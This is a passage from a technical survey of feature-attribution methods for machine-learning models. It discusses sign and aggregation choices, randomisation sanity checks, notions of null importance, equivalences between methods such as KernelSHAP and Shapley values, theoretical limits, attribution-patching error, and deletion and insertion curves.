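| R (princomp) | The first entry is not negative | (0.6, −0.64, 0.48) |

If a researcher compared the Matlab and R results entry by entry, every sign would differ, even though both results describe the same line. Averaging makes this problem worse. *Fast, Exact Bootstrap Principal Component Analysis for p>1 million* (2014) warns that random sign flips between resampled datasets can make an entry's confidence interval include zero even if the entry's absolute value hardly varies.

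The remedy is to fix the sign of the whole vector before comparing. *EasySteer* (2025), a software framework for steering language models, projects labelled positive and negative examples onto the direction and flips the direction if the negative examples score higher on average. Taking the absolute value of each entry would also remove the ambiguity, but it would make different directions, such as (0.6, −0.64, 0.48) and (0.6, 0.64, 0.48), identical.

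### Absolute values and squares

For scores whose signs do carry meaning, taking the absolute value removes the direction of an effect and keeps only its size. This suits someone who wants to know which features matter in either direction, but absolute scores no longer add up to the change in output. In the running example at (1, 2), the Integrated Gradients scores (4, −3) add up to 1, while their absolute values add up to 7. People who look for circuits face the same choice about signs when they decide whether to keep only components with positive effects.

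Squaring also removes the sign, and it gives large scores extra weight. It preserves the ranking of individual scores by absolute size but can change the ranking of their averages. For example, if one feature scores 3 on each of two inputs and another scores 5 and 0, the first has the larger mean absolute score (3 against 2.5), but the second has the larger mean square (12.5 against 9). Squaring also matters in tests that retrain the model.

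Deleting the same sentence from a prompt can affect two models by similar amounts but in different directions. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) deleted sentences from the prompts of yes-or-no questions and compared the effects across language models. In a representative pair, the distance a deletion moved one model's internal state predicted the distance it moved the other's (r² = 0.86). The direction of the movement, towards "yes" or "no", matched much less closely (r² = 0.20). Someone who compared only magnitudes would conclude that one model could stand in for the other, and would often be wrong about which answer a sentence supported.

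### Absolute values in the randomisation test

A well-known dispute about attribution methods depended partly on this choice. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues proposed in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) that an explanation should change if someone destroys what the model has learned. They replaced a trained image classifier's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and compared the pixel scores before and after.

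*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* compared maps from a trained network with maps made after randomising its layers, starting from the top. For Integrated Gradients and gradient times input, the Spearman correlation between the maps stayed high when it was computed on absolute values, but with the signs kept, it fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised. The outline of a bird remained visible in the maps, so the paper warned that a person could mistake a map from a randomised network for a real explanation.

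Sundararajan and Taly (2018), in *A Note about: Local Explanation Methods…*, had already replied to an earlier workshop version. They studied Integrated Gradients on MNIST, a set of handwritten digit images in which nearly 80% of pixels are black. With a black baseline, Integrated Gradients gives every black pixel a score of exactly zero for any network.

For example, suppose a ten-pixel image has eight black pixels that score zero in both the trained and the randomised network. The other two pixels score 2 and 3 in the trained network and −2 and −3 in the randomised one. The rank correlation between the two sets of scores is −1 with signs and +1 with absolute values. If the randomised scores were −3 and −2 instead, the order of their sizes would be reversed, but the absolute correlation would still be 0.98 because both pixels would still rank above the eight tied zeros.

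| Comparison on MNIST | Correlation after randomisation |
|---|---|
| Absolute values, all pixels | Nearly 1.0 |
| Absolute values, non-black pixels only | About 0.4 |
| Signed values, all pixels | 0.0 |

The remaining correlation of 0.4 comes from the Integrated Gradients formula, which multiplies an average slope by the pixel's brightness. Bright pixels therefore tend to get large scores even if the slopes are random. Sundararajan and Taly found an average correlation of 0.42 between sets of scores made by combining the same image with different random slopes.

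In their reply, Sundararajan and Taly explain the numbers convincingly, but the concern about visual inspection remains. If software displays only absolute values, the reader sees the version of the scores that barely changes. They also accept that the display of scores needs more work, and suggest showing positive and negative scores separately.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, describe the 2018 tests as using unsigned scores. The published 2018 paper reports results for both signed and unsigned scores, and it lists Guided Backpropagation and a variant of it, but not Integrated Gradients, among the methods that fail. Binder and colleagues' broader and more serious criticism is that random noise passes the test very well, since two noisy maps are uncorrelated, so a low correlation doesn't show that a method is good. They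 also show that randomising the top layers leaves much of the network's activity in place, so a good explanation should stay partly the same. In their experiments, Guided Backpropagation did badly on the randomisation test but clearly outperformed Integrated Gradients when they covered parts of the image and measured the effect on the output.

Other work changed the test or the methods. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) made gradient times input pass by using the gradients of all possible labels instead of one. This takes competing answers into account, as a contrastive score does explicitly. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that Guided Backpropagation passes on tasks designed to remove confounding factors. In *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2024), Hedström, Weber and colleagues list the use of absolute values among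 the test's flaws. Their replacement keeps the signs and measures how much more disordered the scores become after full randomisation. No method was consistently best by this measure.

Researchers still report unsigned versions of the randomisation test. For example, *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) uses absolute rank correlation. In *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026), the method SplitLRP scores about 1.00 on Spearman correlation after randomisation, but only 0.45 to 0.56 on an index of structural image similarity. Anyone reporting that a method passes or fails the test therefore needs to specify the similarity measure and how they treated signs.

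### Colour channels, embeddings and subwords

Gradient-based methods separately score the red, green and blue values of each pixel in a colour image. Suppose the scores are (3, −2, −1) for one pixel and (1, 1, 0) for another.

| Rule | First pixel | Second pixel |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | 0 | 2 |
| Largest absolute value | 3 | 1 |
| L2 norm (square root of the sum of squares) | 3.74 | 1.41 |

The sum estimates the pixel's overall contribution and preserves completeness. The other two rules measure how strongly the channels act, even if they cancel.

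The same problem is larger in language models, because each token's embedding has hundreds or thousands of dimensions. For gradient times input, summing the scores over dimensions gives the dot product of the gradient and the embedding. Taking the mean instead ranks the tokens in the same order, but taking the L2 norm can rank them very differently.

In *A Multilingual Perspective Towards the Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, Zaman and Belinkov (2022) varied this rule while keeping the rest of each method fixed. They used two multilingual language models, mBERT and XLM-R, trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. They scored the words of an English sentence and of its translation, matched up the words, and computed the Spearman correlation between the two sets of scores. They assumed that a faithful method gives similar explanations for similar inputs.

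| Method | Mean over dimensions | L2 norm |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 0.059 | 0.720 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.188 | 0.610 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.003 | 0.566 |
| Absolute gradient | 0.568 | 0.566 |
| Layer activation | 0.555 | 0.697 |

Gradient times input is the best method in the study under one aggregation rule and among the worst under the other. The absolute gradient performs about the same under both, because it has no negative values to cancel positive ones. A comparison between gradient times input and Integrated Gradients is therefore nearly meaningless unless it states the aggregation rule.

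Layer activation, the second-best method, scores a word by the activity in one layer, without measuring that activity's effect on the answer. A high correlation may therefore mean only that a word and its translation have activations of similar size, so it does not show that the L2 norm measures influence better. The L2 version of gradient times input also depends on the embedding's coordinates. With gradient (1, −1) and embedding (1, 1), the products are 1 and −1, whose L2 norm is 1.41. Rotating the coordinates by 45 degrees turns the gradient into (0, −1.41) and the embedding into (1.41, 0), and the norm becomes 0, while the dot product is 0 in both cases. The model still computes the same function if later weights compensate for the rotation.

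Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh used a different test on the language model Gemma-2b. They masked the words a method ranked highest and had another model fill the gaps to favour the foil. They then recorded the share of words they had to mask before the prediction changed, up to a limit of 50%.

| Score | Film reviews (SST-2) | Film reviews (IMDB) | News topics (AG News) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, L1 norm (sum of absolute values) | 33.5% | 29.1% | 42.9% |
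| Gradient, L2 norm | 33.4% | 31.0% | 42.6% |
| Gradient times input, dot product | 40.5% | 36.1% | 43.1% |
| Integrated Gradients | 45.7% | 43.3% | 43.8% |
| Random order | 44.6% | 43.8% | 44.0% |

The choice between the two norms made little difference, while the dot product did worse on the film reviews. Integrated Gradients did no better than chance, but this may be due to its implementation, which approximated the integral with five steps, although the method's inventors advise at least 20. The implementation also divided the target scores and the foil scores by their respective L2 norms before subtracting, which can reverse signs. If two words score (6, 8) for the target and (4, 3) for the foil, the difference is (2, 5). After the division it is (0.6, 0.8) − (0.8, 0.6) = (−0.2, 0.2), and the first word appears to favour the foil.

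Many models also split words into several tokens, and studies combine the pieces differently. Suppose a text contains three words with these token scores:

| Word | Token scores | Sum | Mean | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| unbelievable | 2, 2, −1 | **3** | 1 | 2 |
| dull | 2.5 | 2.5 | **2.5** | 2.5 |
| rewatch | 4, −3 | 1 | 0.5 | **4** |

Different rules for combining token scores can rank different words first. *TopEx* (2023) sums Shapley values over a word's tokens, while *Learning to Explain* (2026) takes the maximum. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) scores whole sentences by averaging their token scores, which avoids favouring long sentences. To compare models that split text differently, *ABLE* (2026) spreads each token's score evenly over its characters, then adds up the character scores in each word. This gives every model the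 same units, although the even spread is only a convention.

The aggregation rule doesn't always matter. *Can Input Attributions Explain Inductive Reasoning in In-Context Learning?* (2024) replaced the sum with the maximum when scoring the examples in a prompt, and the overall trend was the same. *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?* (2026) compared the mean and the maximum of SAE activations over a text, and the choice mattered for only one combination of model and layer. The SAE for that combination sets nearly all features to zero on any given token, so the means were too close to zero to be reliable.

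A combined score may also differ from the score a method would give the whole unit directly. For the product x1·x2·x3 at (1, 1, 1) with a zero baseline, each feature has a Shapley value of ⅓, so x1 and x2 together get ⅔. Treating x1 and x2 as a single feature leaves two features, which get ½ each. *On the reliability of feature attribution methods for speech classification* (2025) found that, on tasks that depend on words, removing whole words at a time made scores more reliable, but adding up scores for small pieces of sound did not.

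### Averaging over examples

Researchers often average scores over many inputs to describe a model in general. For the running example, gradient times input gives these scores at two inputs:

| Input | x1 | x2 |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | 5 | −2 |
| (−1, 2) | −5 | −6 |
| Signed mean | 0 | −4 |
| Mean absolute value | 5 | 4 |

The signed mean ranks x2 as more important and gives x1 no importance, while the mean absolute value ranks x1 higher. Both averages are correct. The signed mean for x1 is zero because x1 raises the output as much as it lowers it over these inputs, and its mean absolute value is high because it has a large effect each time.

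The signed mean is a poor measure of importance when features are centred on zero, as they often are after standardisation. For a linear model, every feature's mean score over the data is then zero. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) adds up the influence of one part of a model on another over a training dataset. It also computes an absolute version of this total to find strong interactions that cancel in the signed one.

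Totals can also be high simply because a feature is common. *Accelerating the Global Aggregation of Local Explanations* (2023) warns that a word like "the" can get a high total from many small, noisy scores. If "the" scores 0.01 on each of 1,000 occurrences and "awful" scores 2 on each of four, "the" has the higher total, 10 to 8. Dividing by the number of occurrences gives means of 0.01 and 2, which describe each word's effect when it appears rather than its effect on the whole dataset.

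### Averaging several methods

When methods disagree, whether averaging their outputs helps depends on whether they estimate the same quantity. In the running example at (1, 2), the two single-order estimates of the Shapley values, (3, −2) and (5, −4), average to the exact values, (4, −3), because their errors cancel.

Averaging the scores from gradient times input, (5, −2), and Integrated Gradients, (4, −3), gives (4.5, −2.5). Both lists were already correct, so averaging cancelled no errors. The averaged scores credit each feature with three quarters of the interaction term, and they add up to 2 although the output is 1. They estimate the average of the two methods' target quantities, and adding a third method would change that target again.

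Signs are a particular problem for aggregation because positive and negative scores can cancel. *When Can You Trust Your Explanations?* (2024) considers three methods that give a feature the scores v, v and −2v. Their average is zero, the same as if every method had found the feature irrelevant. The paper instead averages the feature's rankings and subtracts a penalty when the methods disagree about its sign. This prevents the feature from looking irrelevant just because its scores cancel, but it treats the disagreement as a sign of instability when the methods may only have different baselines.

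*Fighting the disagreement in Explainable Machine Learning with consensus* (2023) rescales scores to between 0 and 1 before combining them, and gives more weight to accurate models and confident predictions. On datasets with known relevant features, this method separated relevant from irrelevant features better than a plain average did. *WISCA* (2025) develops a similar weighting. Rescaling signed scores this way is risky because it can rank a feature with no effect above one with a large negative effect. For example, it turns (4, 0, −3) into (1, 0.43, 0).

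Another approach is to choose the weights that optimise a stated criterion. *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations* (2020) shows how to combine two methods so that the result is no more sensitive to small changes in the input than the less sensitive of the two. Low sensitivity alone isn't enough, because a method that returned the same scores for every input would have zero sensitivity. *Provably Better Explanations with Optimized Aggregation of Feature Attributions* (2024) recommends optimising robustness together with a second quality measure by default. The resulting scores are the best available mixture by those measures, but they may not be closer to a true explanation.

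A consensus can still be useful for a specific task. *Faithfulness to Refusal* (2026) averaged the rankings that LRP and Integrated Gradients gave to parts of language models, then removed the lowest-ranked parts and measured perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting text. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B:

| Ranking | Perplexity after removal |
|---|---|
| LRP alone | 830 |
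| LRP averaged with randomly shuffled Integrated Gradients ranks | 119 |
| LRP averaged with Integrated Gradients | 66.1 |
| Parts that LRP selects and Integrated Gradients does not | 28.0 |
| Only parts that both methods rank low | 10.7 |

The paper concludes that the benefit requires real agreement between the methods. The results with shuffled ranks only partly support this, because averaging LRP with random numbers produced most of the improvement. A selection based on disagreement also beat the average.

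*Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model* (Elangovan and Ting, 2026) objects that aggregation treats the differences between methods as a problem to remove rather than something to study. The paper measured how much the explanations of chest X-ray classifiers changed during further training. The network InceptionV3 was more stable than DenseNet201 when the method was LayerCAM, with an overlap of 0.777 against 0.699, but less stable when it was Grad-CAM++, at 0.643 against 0.690. Averaging the two methods' overlaps would put InceptionV3 slightly ahead, at 0.710 against 0.695, and hide that its stability depends far more on the method than DenseNet201's does.

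## The argument that comparison is ill-posed, and the cases that escape it

A different unit, baseline, sign convention or aggregation rule can change an attribution while the model stays the same. Some researchers conclude that it is a mistake to compare methods whose settings differ. Their argument has four steps:

1. Every method fixes a specification, whether or not its users state it.
2. Different specifications generally define different quantities.
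3. A difference between two quantities is no evidence that anyone computed either of them wrongly.
4. Disagreement across specifications is therefore no evidence about which method is better.

Sarpong and Commey defend a strong version of the claim that comparison is ill-posed. Under their "Principle 1", a disagreement between two methods is informative about the model only to the extent that the methods share a value function, a baseline, a path and a perturbation distribution. The plain gradient and KernelSHAP share so little that, in their words, "it would be strange if they agreed". In *Null importance*, Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026) extend the argument to benchmarks, writing that methods should "neither be swapped interchangeably within an analysis nor benchmarked against one another" unless they are known to target the same notion of relevance. Taken literally, this would rule out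 many published rankings of methods.

### What a score of zero means

Raskutti and colleagues approach importance by starting with null importance, a precise definition of what it means for a feature to be irrelevant, much as a null hypothesis defines what it means for a drug to have no effect. They distinguish functional, statistical, risk-based and causal notions, and the statistical notion has two forms.

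The notions give different results for a simple causal chain. Suppose fertiliser raises the nitrogen in the soil, nitrogen raises the crop yield, and fertiliser has no other effect on yield. A model receives measurements of both fertiliser and nitrogen but predicts yield from nitrogen alone.

| Notion | A feature is irrelevant if | Is fertiliser irrelevant? |
|---|---|---|
| Functional | Changing it never changes the model's output | Yes |
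| Statistical, marginal | It is independent of the outcome | No |
| Statistical, conditional | It adds no information about the outcome once the other features are known | Yes |
| Risk-based | The best model of a given type predicts equally well without it | Yes |
| Causal | Changing it in the world would not change the outcome | No |

A farmer who read "fertiliser: 0" as advice would lose the crop, although the score is correct for the model.

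The three notions give the same answer here, but not in other cases. If two columns are copies of each other and the model averages them, neither column adds information to the other, but the model's output depends on both. If the outcome and the second feature x2 both equal x1², and only linear models are allowed, x2 adds no information to x1, but dropping it makes the predictions worse because no linear function of x1 can reproduce x1².

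Raskutti and colleagues also distinguish the null that a method targets from the null that its zero score identifies. Integrated Gradients targets functional relevance. A feature that never affects the output scores zero, but so can a feature that does. For example, x·(3 − x) is 0 at both x = 0 and x = 3, so with a zero baseline, Integrated Gradients gives x a score of 0 at x = 3. The positive slopes in the first half of the path cancel the negative slopes in the second half.

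Shapley values have a similar gap. In a chain where x1 affects x2, x2 affects x3, and only x3 affects the outcome directly, x1 is useless for prediction once x3 is available. But Shapley values also average over the subsets without x3, where x1 does help, so x1 gets a positive score. In the researchers' simulations, SAGE, which applies Shapley values to a model's prediction error, assigned more importance to the upstream features of such chains than any other method they tried.

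In the same simulations, Integrated Gradients, permutation importance and a score based on partial dependence (the average prediction at each value of a feature) flagged the same features on all ten types of dataset. These methods work in very different ways, but all are sensitive to how the function uses a feature. Part of the agreement looks accidental, because the paper shows that partial dependence is flat in theory for a product of two independent features centred on zero. The score presumably detected these features only because the sample averages were not exactly zero.

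### Different methods, same quantity

Some methods don't fix a specification. Mean decrease in impurity, a common score for tree models, credits a feature with the improvement in fit at every split that uses it. If x2 is a copy of x1, the two tie at every split, and the software's tie-breaking rule determines which gets the credit. Raskutti and colleagues conclude that this score doesn't target any single notion of relevance. Calling the program's average result the target would not explain what the number means.

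The claim that different specifications define different quantities is usually true, but methods that look unrelated can share a target. The best-known case is Lundberg and Lee's result that KernelSHAP's regression returns exact Shapley values under one particular weighting. With d features, each combination that switches on s of them gets the weight

(d − 1) / [C(d, s) · s · (d − s)]

where C(d, s) is the number of ways to choose s features out of d. The weight is infinite when all features are off or all are on, so the fit has to match those two outputs exactly.

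In the running example, f(x1, x2) = 3·x1 − 2·x2 + x1·x2 at (1, 2) with a zero baseline, the output is 0 with both features off, 3 with only x1 on, −4 with only x2 on, and 1 with both on. The fit must match the first and last of these outputs exactly, so the intercept is 0 and the scores add up to 1. If x1 gets φ, x2 gets 1 − φ. The other two combinations have equal weights, and the fit misses them by 3 − φ and φ − 5. The sum of the squared misses is smallest at φ = 4, so the scores are (4, −3), the exact Shapley values.

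The equivalence holds only if both sides use the same value function and the regression covers every combination of features. Sarpong and Commey state it for the interventional value function.

A second equivalence is between gradient times input and the ε-rule, one form of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). The ε-rule passes a unit's score back to its inputs in proportion to what each contributed, with a small constant ε in the denominator for stability. For example, suppose a network has one hidden unit, h = max(0, 3·x1 − x2), and outputs 2h. At (1, 2), the contributions to h are 3 and −2, so h is 1 and the output is 2. Ignoring ε, LRP gives x1 a score of (3/1)·2 = 6 and x2 a score of (−2/1)·2 = −4. The gradient is (6, −2), so gradient times input also gives (6, −4).

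According to Sarpong and Commey, the equivalence holds for networks that use this type of unit (a ReLU), have no bias terms, and apply the ε-rule in every layer. If the hidden unit has a bias of 1, the output becomes 4, but gradient times input stays at (6, −4). If LRP still divides by the inputs' total contribution of 1, it gives (12, −8). If it counts the bias as a third contribution, the bias keeps a score of 2 and the inputs again get (6, −4). Whether the equivalence holds could therefore depend on how an LRP program handles biases.

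The notions of null importance can also coincide. Raskutti and colleagues prove that marginal and causal irrelevance are the same if an experimenter assigns the feature at random, so researchers can use a purely statistical score from a randomised trial to answer a causal question. Functional and conditional irrelevance coincide if the features determine the outcome exactly, no feature is redundant, and some technical conditions hold.

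### Not an error, but still informative

When two methods measure different quantities, a disagreement between their results is usually not evidence of error, but it can be if a theorem links the quantities. For the same output and the same single baseline, Integrated Gradients and Shapley values can divide the change in output differently, but each method's scores must add up to that change. On the running example, Integrated Gradients computed with a single step, evaluated at the input, would return (5, −2). These scores add up to 3, while the Shapley values add up to 1, so one of the two computations must be wrong.

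A difference between two scores can also tell us something about the model when neither score is wrong. In the running example, setting x1 to zero changes the output from 1 to −4, so x1 has a removal score of 5, while its Shapley value is 4. If the features did not interact, the two scores would be equal, even if the function were nonlinear in each feature, so the gap of 1 shows that x1 interacts with x2.

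A gap between gradient times input and Integrated Gradients shows that the function isn't linear, but not that its features interact. For the function x² at x = 1 with a zero baseline, gradient times input gives 2 and Integrated Gradients gives 1, even though there is only one feature.

Interventional and conditional Shapley values agree when features are independent, so if their exact values differ, the features must be dependent. This is information about the data, and an analyst could take it as a warning that the interventional scores rely on unrealistic combinations of features.

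Principle 1 is therefore too strong as a claim about models. The narrower claim that such a gap doesn't show which method is better still holds. Neither the removal score of 5 nor the Shapley value of 4 is better until someone specifies a question to which only one of them is the answer.

### Using several methods together

Some researchers accept that methods measure different things and therefore recommend using several. The *XALIGN* interface shows the results of three attribution methods next to if-then rules extracted from the same random forest. Its developers treat contradictions as prompts for further investigation, and experts use their knowledge of the field to resolve them. Elangovan and Ting argue that anyone who claims a model's explanations are stable in general needs to test several methods or limit the claim to one method. They reject relying on a single well-chosen method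 because there are no accepted criteria for choosing it.

If two methods measure different quantities, their agreement is weak confirmation and their disagreement may not be a contradiction. In XALIGN, the size of a square shows how many rules involve a given range of values, but not how many cases those rules apply to. A large square next to an attribution near zero may therefore mean very little, as the developers partly acknowledge. A credit expert can't resolve that mismatch with knowledge of credit, and might also prefer whichever explanation is more plausible. If the model is using a bad reason, that preference would hide it.

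The evidence for XALIGN's usefulness is thin. Three specialists found that it helped them identify influential features and avoid trusting predictions too much, though the one with no background in explanation methods had more trouble connecting rules to attributions. Elangovan and Ting's experiment is limited in a different way, because both of its methods, LayerCAM and Grad-CAM++, use gradients to weight a layer's activations. Even if the two had agreed, this would not have shown that the explanations were stable in general.

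Using several methods seems most useful when the user knows in advance what a difference between their results would mean, as with removal scores and Shapley values.

### One framework for eight methods

Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, make the choice between methods more precise. They show that eight popular methods all approximate the model f near an input x0 with a simple model g, usually a linear one. Each chooses the g that minimises

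E[ℓ(f, g, x0, ξ)]

where ξ is random noise that generates points around x0, and the loss ℓ measures how badly g matches f at those points. The methods differ only in the neighbourhood and the loss.

| Method | Neighbourhood | What g has to match |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Normally distributed noise, shrinking to nothing | Slopes |
| SmoothGrad | Normally distributed noise of a fixed size | Slopes |
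| C-LIME (a continuous variant of LIME) | Normally distributed noise of a fixed size | Outputs |
| Integrated Gradients | The line from zero to the input | Slopes |
| Gradient times input | The end of that line next to the input | Slopes |
| LIME | Features switched on and off, with LIME's weights | Outputs |
| KernelSHAP | Features switched on and off, with Shapley weights | Outputs |
| Occlusion | One feature at a time | Outputs |

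In the running example, the slopes that best match f along the line are 4 and −1.5, the same averages used to compute the Integrated Gradients scores. The framework also makes it easy to see that SmoothGrad and C-LIME converge to the same explanation. Both use the same neighbourhood, though SmoothGrad averages slopes and C-LIME fits a regression to outputs. The framework does not cover some methods, including Grad-CAM, Guided Backpropagation and DeepLIFT.

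Han and colleagues then prove a "no free lunch" theorem. Let d be the smallest worst-case loss that any simple model can achieve over the whole input space. However well an explanation fits one neighbourhood, its worst-case loss in some other neighbourhood is at least d.

For example, every straight line misses the curve f(x) = 1 − e^(−5x) by at least 0.24 somewhere between 0 and 1, so d is 0.24 if the loss is the absolute error. The tangent at x = 1 is almost perfect near 1, but it misses by 0.96 at x = 0. The theorem follows almost directly from the definition of d, but it does show that "which explanation is best?" has no answer for a non-linear model until someone specifies a neighbourhood.

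Once someone has chosen the neighbourhood and the loss, every method's error can be measured on the same scale. But that choice also determines which method will have the lowest error, because none can beat the one that minimises that loss over that neighbourhood, except through estimation error. Han and colleagues also propose, as a minimum requirement, that a method should be able to recover the model exactly if the model is simple enough to equal some g. This can rule out a method, but it can't choose between methods for a model that no g matches.

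### What complete and linear methods cannot guarantee

Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem limits what anyone can infer about a model's behaviour near an input from the scores of attribution methods that satisfy both completeness and linearity, such as Integrated Gradients and SHAP. Surveys often cite the theorem to support the claim that disagreement is inevitable. Sarpong and Commey summarise it as showing that no attribution method can satisfy a short list of intuitive properties at once, so that disagreement is mathematically unavoidable. The theorem does not show this, because it is about methods that do satisfy both of its properties.

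Suppose two models each have a single feature, x, with a baseline of 0. A user wants to know whether raising x slightly from 1 would raise the output.

| | Output at 0 | Output at 0.8 | Output at 1 | Slope at 1 | Complete score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0 | 0.3 | 0.5 | +1 | 0.5 |
| Model B | 0 | 0.7 | 0.5 | −1 | 0.5 |

Completeness requires the score to equal the model's output at 1 minus its output at 0. Both models therefore get 0.5, although raising x increases one output and lowers the other. Conversely, changing model A's output at 0 to −1, while keeping its outputs near x = 1 the same, raises its score to 1.5 without changing the answer to the user's question.

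Bilodeau and colleagues generalise this example. For any behaviour near the input and any score, they construct a model that behaves that way and receives that score. They also consider tests that use only the score to distinguish two kinds of behaviour, such as rising and falling. A test's sensitivity is its lowest probability of detecting a falling model, and its specificity is its lowest probability of correctly passing a rising one. For every complete and linear method, the two add up to at most 1, which is no better than a coin toss.

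The theorem assumes that part of the baseline lies outside the neighbourhood of interest, and that the class of possible models includes functions that bend freely outside it, as ReLU networks do. It fails for linear models, where the score does show which way to change a feature. It applies to two common uses of attributions: deciding which way to change a feature to get a better outcome, and checking whether a model responds to a feature it should ignore, such as a watermark on an X-ray. It doesn't apply to dividing the change from the baseline among the features. It also doesn't imply that methods disagree. In the table, Integrated Gradients and Shapley values agree perfectly on both models, but neither can be used to decide whether to raise x.

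A worst-case result doesn't show how often the problem occurs. Bilodeau and colleagues studied a simple family of models, a·xⁿ − x with a drawn at random. They proved that, under a condition on the baseline, any complete and linear score and the slope have opposite signs 25% to 50% of the time. They also trained neural networks on standard tabular and image datasets and moved individual features by up to 10% of their range. SHAP and Integrated Gradients predicted the effects about as well as random guessing. On simple tabular data, the gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME could do better. On images, every method was close to random, so completeness can't be the only cause of failure there.

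The plain gradient answers the question if the change is small enough. In the table it is +1 for model A and −1 for model B. How small the change has to be depends on the model. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) proves that the gradient at one point gives no information about behaviour elsewhere if the model could be any polynomial, because for any outputs at other points, some polynomial has those outputs and that gradient. The gradient becomes informative if the slopes are bounded and can't change too fast. For example, if the slope is 1 and changes by at most 10 per unit of input, increasing the input by less than 2·1/10 = 0.2 is certain to raise the output.

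These results weaken the final step of the argument. A gradient is provably better than an Integrated Gradients score for finding the effect of a sufficiently small change, although the gap between the two doesn't show this.

### Measuring the error of attribution patching

No dispute about targets arises when one method exists only to approximate another, as attribution patching uses the gradient to approximate the result of activation patching. For a patch that changes a component's activation from a to a + δ, and a metric M, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, write the error as

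M(a + δ) − M(a) − ∇M·δ = ½·δᵀHδ + remainder

where H is the matrix of second derivatives of M. The first term on the right measures how much the metric curves in the direction of the patch. They propose adding this term to the estimate, which costs about one extra backward pass, or dividing the patch into several small steps and correcting each one.

In the example f(x) = 1 − e^(−5x), attribution patching estimates a fall of 0.034, when the actual fall is 0.993. One correction raises the estimate to 0.118, and correcting in five steps raises it to 0.867.

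Zhang and Wang tested 14 combinations of model and task, using language models with 124 million to 9 billion parameters. They took the five components with the largest true effects, averaged the absolute errors of their estimates, and divided by the range of the true effects. The error of attribution patching ranged from 7% to 69%. These are some of the results:

| Model and task | Attribution patching | One correction | Five steps |
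|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, completing a name | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, completing a name | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% |
| Pythia-410M, completing a name | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% |
| Pythia-410M, recalling a fact | 68.7% | 65.6% | 64.4% |

In the third row, the patch is so large that a single correction overshoots and makes the estimate worse. The last row is harder to explain, because the corrected estimate and Integrated Gradients along the same path should both approach the true effect as the steps get smaller. Yet Integrated Gradients still had an error of 63.9% with ten steps. Errors that barely change suggest either extremely sharp variation along the path or a problem other than the curvature the correction targets.

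The errors matter for circuits because they can change how components rank. In GPT-2, one attention head that detects repeated words ranks 7th by activation patching but 27th by attribution patching, which underestimates its effect by a factor of 4.4. The correction raises it to 12th.

To find such cases with little computation, Zhang and Wang divide the size of the curvature term by the size of the original estimate. A ratio near 1 means the correction is about as large as the estimate. The ratio is 2.5 for the exponential example and 1.32 for the misranked head. On Pythia-410M, flagging estimates with a ratio above 0.3 caught 89% of those that were off by more than half, but only 36% of the flagged estimates were that far off. The ratio is therefore more useful for choosing which estimates to recompute than for judging any one component.

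All these percentages measure error relative to activation patching with a particular metric and replacement input. They can't show that this setup measures the right effect. This limit applies to Zhang and Wang's own test of GIM, a method designed to find faithful circuits made of connections. GIM did significantly worse than attribution patching on 12 of 13 tasks, but they note that this doesn't count against GIM in its intended use.

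### Four steps for investigating a disagreement

Sarpong and Commey's protocol for disagreements has four steps: check the outputs and features, compare the value functions and baselines, measure the approximation errors, and report a substantive disagreement only if everything so far matches.

Suppose two analysts explain the price that the running example predicts for a machine part. One reports Integrated Gradients scores of (6, 3) for weight and thickness, and the other reports estimated Shapley values of (3, −2), so they disagree about whether thickness raises or lowers the price. The first check finds no difference, because both analysts explain the price in dollars and score the same two features. The second check shows that the first analyst used a baseline thickness of 4 millimetres, while the other used 0. With a baseline of 0, Integrated Gradients gives (4, −3). The third check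 shows that the second analyst sampled only one order of adding the features. Averaging over both orders also gives (4, −3), so the two explanations no longer differ.

The protocol omits two items that Principle 1 includes, the path and the perturbation distribution. The path matters, for example, when the function returns the smaller of two inputs. At (1, 3) with a zero baseline, Integrated Gradients gives (1, 0) and Shapley values give (½, ½). The outputs, features and baselines match, and both computations are exact, so the protocol would count this as a substantive disagreement. But the methods take different routes from the baseline to the input, and their results differ because the two inputs interact, not because either method failed. Comparing the paths in the second step would prevent this error.

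The protocol fails at its first step when one method scores words and another scores attention heads. To compare those outputs, researchers have to apply the same test to both.

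## Tests that remove features and retrain the model

The usual way to compare methods that score input features is to remove the features each method ranks highest and measure how much the model's output changes.

### Deletion and insertion curves

Suppose a classifier assigns a probability of 0.9 that a photograph shows a dog, and two methods rank four regions of the photograph in opposite orders. A deletion curve shows how the probability changes as a researcher removes the regions one by one, highest-ranked first. An insertion curve shows how it changes as the researcher adds the regions to an empty image in the same order.

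| Order | Probability after each removal | Deletion score | Probability after each restoration | Insertion score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head, body, grass, sky | 0.5, 0.2, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.54 | 0.6, 0.8, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.80 |
| Sky, grass, body, head | 0.9, 0.8, 0.6, 0.1 | 0.24 | 0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 0.9 | 0.43 |

Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, give the formula for the deletion score, the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC). It is the sum of the drops from the original probability, divided by the number of steps plus one, so the first ordering gets (0.4 + 0.7 + 0.8 + 0.8)/5 = 0.54. Researchers then average this score over many images. The insertion score here is the average height of its curve. Higher is better for both. Both depend only on the order of the features, not on the units of the scores used to rank them.

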